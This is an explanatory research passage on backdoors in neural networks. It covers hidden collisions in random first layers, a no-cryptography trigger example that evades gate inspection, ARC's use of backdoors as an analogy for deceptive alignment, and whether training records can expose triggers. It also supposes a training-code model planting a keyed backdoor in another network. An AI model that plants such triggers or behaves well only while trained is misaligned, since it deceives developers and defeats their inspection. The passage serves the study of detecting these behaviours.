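A model that writes training code could, like a human engineer, generate a key and plant a backdoor in another network through that network's weights or the random numbers used in its training. None of the limits on learning would prevent this. The first model would then be an attacker on the training run, and its transcripts and the code it ran might contain the key. Ordinary gradient descent on the second network would still not have produced the keyed structure.

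### Hidden behaviour in random weights

Some of the billions of random numbers a network starts with may create behaviour that nobody can find. This happens in the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, whose first layer is a fixed random matrix $A$ with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs. Even without a planted backdoor, such a network maps some pairs of very different inputs to nearly the same output.

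The difference between these hidden pairs and the pairs that can be found depends on how strongly the first layer compresses its input. For a typical vector $z$ of +1s and −1s, each entry of $Az$ has a magnitude of about $\sqrt n$. The table shows the largest entry of $Az$ as a fraction of $\sqrt n$, ignoring constants, for the best vectors that exist and for the best that a known efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find.

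| Inputs per output, $n/m$ | Best vector that exists, $2^{-n/m}$ | Best known efficient algorithm, $\sqrt{m/n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| 50 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.14 |

The image network of Bogdanov and colleagues has about three inputs per output. At that ratio, the hidden vectors are only a few times better than those an algorithm can find. The gap becomes enormous only when the first layer compresses its input much more.

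If nobody holds the key, these pairs are unlikely to cause harm, because nobody can search for them efficiently and the chance of finding one of the best vectors by accident is around $2^{-n}$. However, a certificate that no two distant inputs produce nearly the same output would be false for such a network. And anyone who found an efficient algorithm for the underlying lattice problem could exploit every network of this kind.

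Training neither creates nor removes these pairs. The first layer is fixed, and the pairs almost never occur in the training data, so the loss does not train the later layers to treat them specially. The hidden behaviour is a property of random compression and is unrelated to what the network has learned.

In one sense, random starting weights depend on a short key, because software usually generates them from a seed. Anyone with the seed can reproduce every starting weight. But the seed gives no known advantage in finding colliding inputs, because it only reveals $A$, which an examiner with the weights can already see.

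### Obfuscation without cryptography

A behaviour could also stay hidden in a network simply because nobody understands how the network works. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, raised this possibility in 2024 when it published Christiano and colleagues' results on backdoors. ARC was interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training but acts against its developers' wishes when it detects signs that training is over. In this analogy, those signs correspond to the trigger and the training process corresponds to the attacker.

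ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls it "rather unlikely" that ordinary training would produce the obfuscated pseudorandom function used in the impossibility proof. ARC considers it "much more plausible" that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, and notes that researchers already find most networks largely incomprehensible. It therefore treats obfuscation as a possible obstacle to detecting deceptive alignment in practice.

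Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a trigger that is hard to notice even though no cryptography is involved. With four input bits, the original function is $f = x_3x_4$, which is 1 when both bits are 1. The altered function is

$$f^* = \big((x_1 \lor x_4x_2)\,x_2 \lor x_4x_3\big)\,x_3 ,$$

where $\lor$ means "or". Multiplying this out gives $x_1x_2x_3 \lor x_3x_4$, which differs from $f$ only on the input 1110. The same pattern works for any number of bits, so with 100 bits the trigger is one input in $2^{100}$.

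An examiner might look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs on the trigger. This works on the multiplied-out version, because the term $x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1}$ is almost never 1 on random inputs, but it fails on the original version of $f^*$, where every gate receives each possible combination on at least an eighth of random inputs. Even so, anyone who simplifies the original formula can see the trigger. Informal obfuscation can therefore defeat a particular method of inspection, but unlike cryptographic obfuscation, it offers no proof that every efficient method fails.

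Later work supports ARC's doubts about exact cryptographic structure. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that cryptographic functions are normally carefully designed, and that small changes can destroy their security. Gradient descent makes many small changes, without any pressure to preserve a property that does not affect the loss. However, Bogdanov and colleagues also found cryptographic hardness in an ordinary random matrix, which nobody designed for that purpose. Their result makes it harder to dismiss unplanned hardness entirely, although it concerns a layer that training leaves fixed.

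The loss also barely constrains behaviour on very rare triggers. ARC argues that training would remove a hidden behaviour that appeared too often. The rough threshold is one over the VC dimension, which for a neural network is similar to the number of weights. In a network with 7 billion weights, a behaviour that appears on far fewer than one in 7 billion inputs would probably never affect the loss, assuming that the number of training examples is roughly proportional to the number of weights. Such a behaviour could survive training, but since the loss would not reward it, it would have to be a by-product of something that training does reward. ARC is concerned that training might reward general strategies for pursuing goals that also lead to deception. This could explain a hidden behaviour, but not why it would depend on a cryptographic key.

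### The training record as a substitute for the key

ARC responds to its own worry by pointing out that developers can observe the whole training process as well as the finished model. In the impossibility proof, the original key would let a defender compute the original function on the suspicious input and compare the outputs. ARC suggests that a record of training might help an examiner in a similar way. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the same work, Hilton (2024) recommends studying the training data and watching the model during training to see when a backdoor appears.

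Keeping such a record of training is practical. A copy of 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 14 gigabytes, so a thousand copies from different points in training would take 14 terabytes. A developer who also keeps the data, code and random seeds could in principle rerun the training. If there was no attacker, the record contains everything that determined the final weights, so no outsider holds a secret that the developer lacks.

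The analogy is weaker for using the record. A defender with a cryptographic key can run a simple test, but there is no known procedure for extracting a trigger from the large amount of data in a training record. An obfuscator also starts with a readable program, which the defender can recover from a record of the construction. Training by gradient descent may never produce a readable version, since the network can be as hard to understand halfway through training as at the end. The record might still show which examples caused a sudden change in behaviour, but this would help only if the change were visible on inputs that the defender thought to test.

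Researchers could formally study whether the record is enough, which is still an open question. ARC proposes changing the game between attacker and defender so that the defender sees every step of the attacker's computation. It also suggests limiting the attacker's computing power, or requiring the original function to come from training on a data set. These changes would make the attacker more like an ordinary training run, which has no secret key and leaves a complete record.
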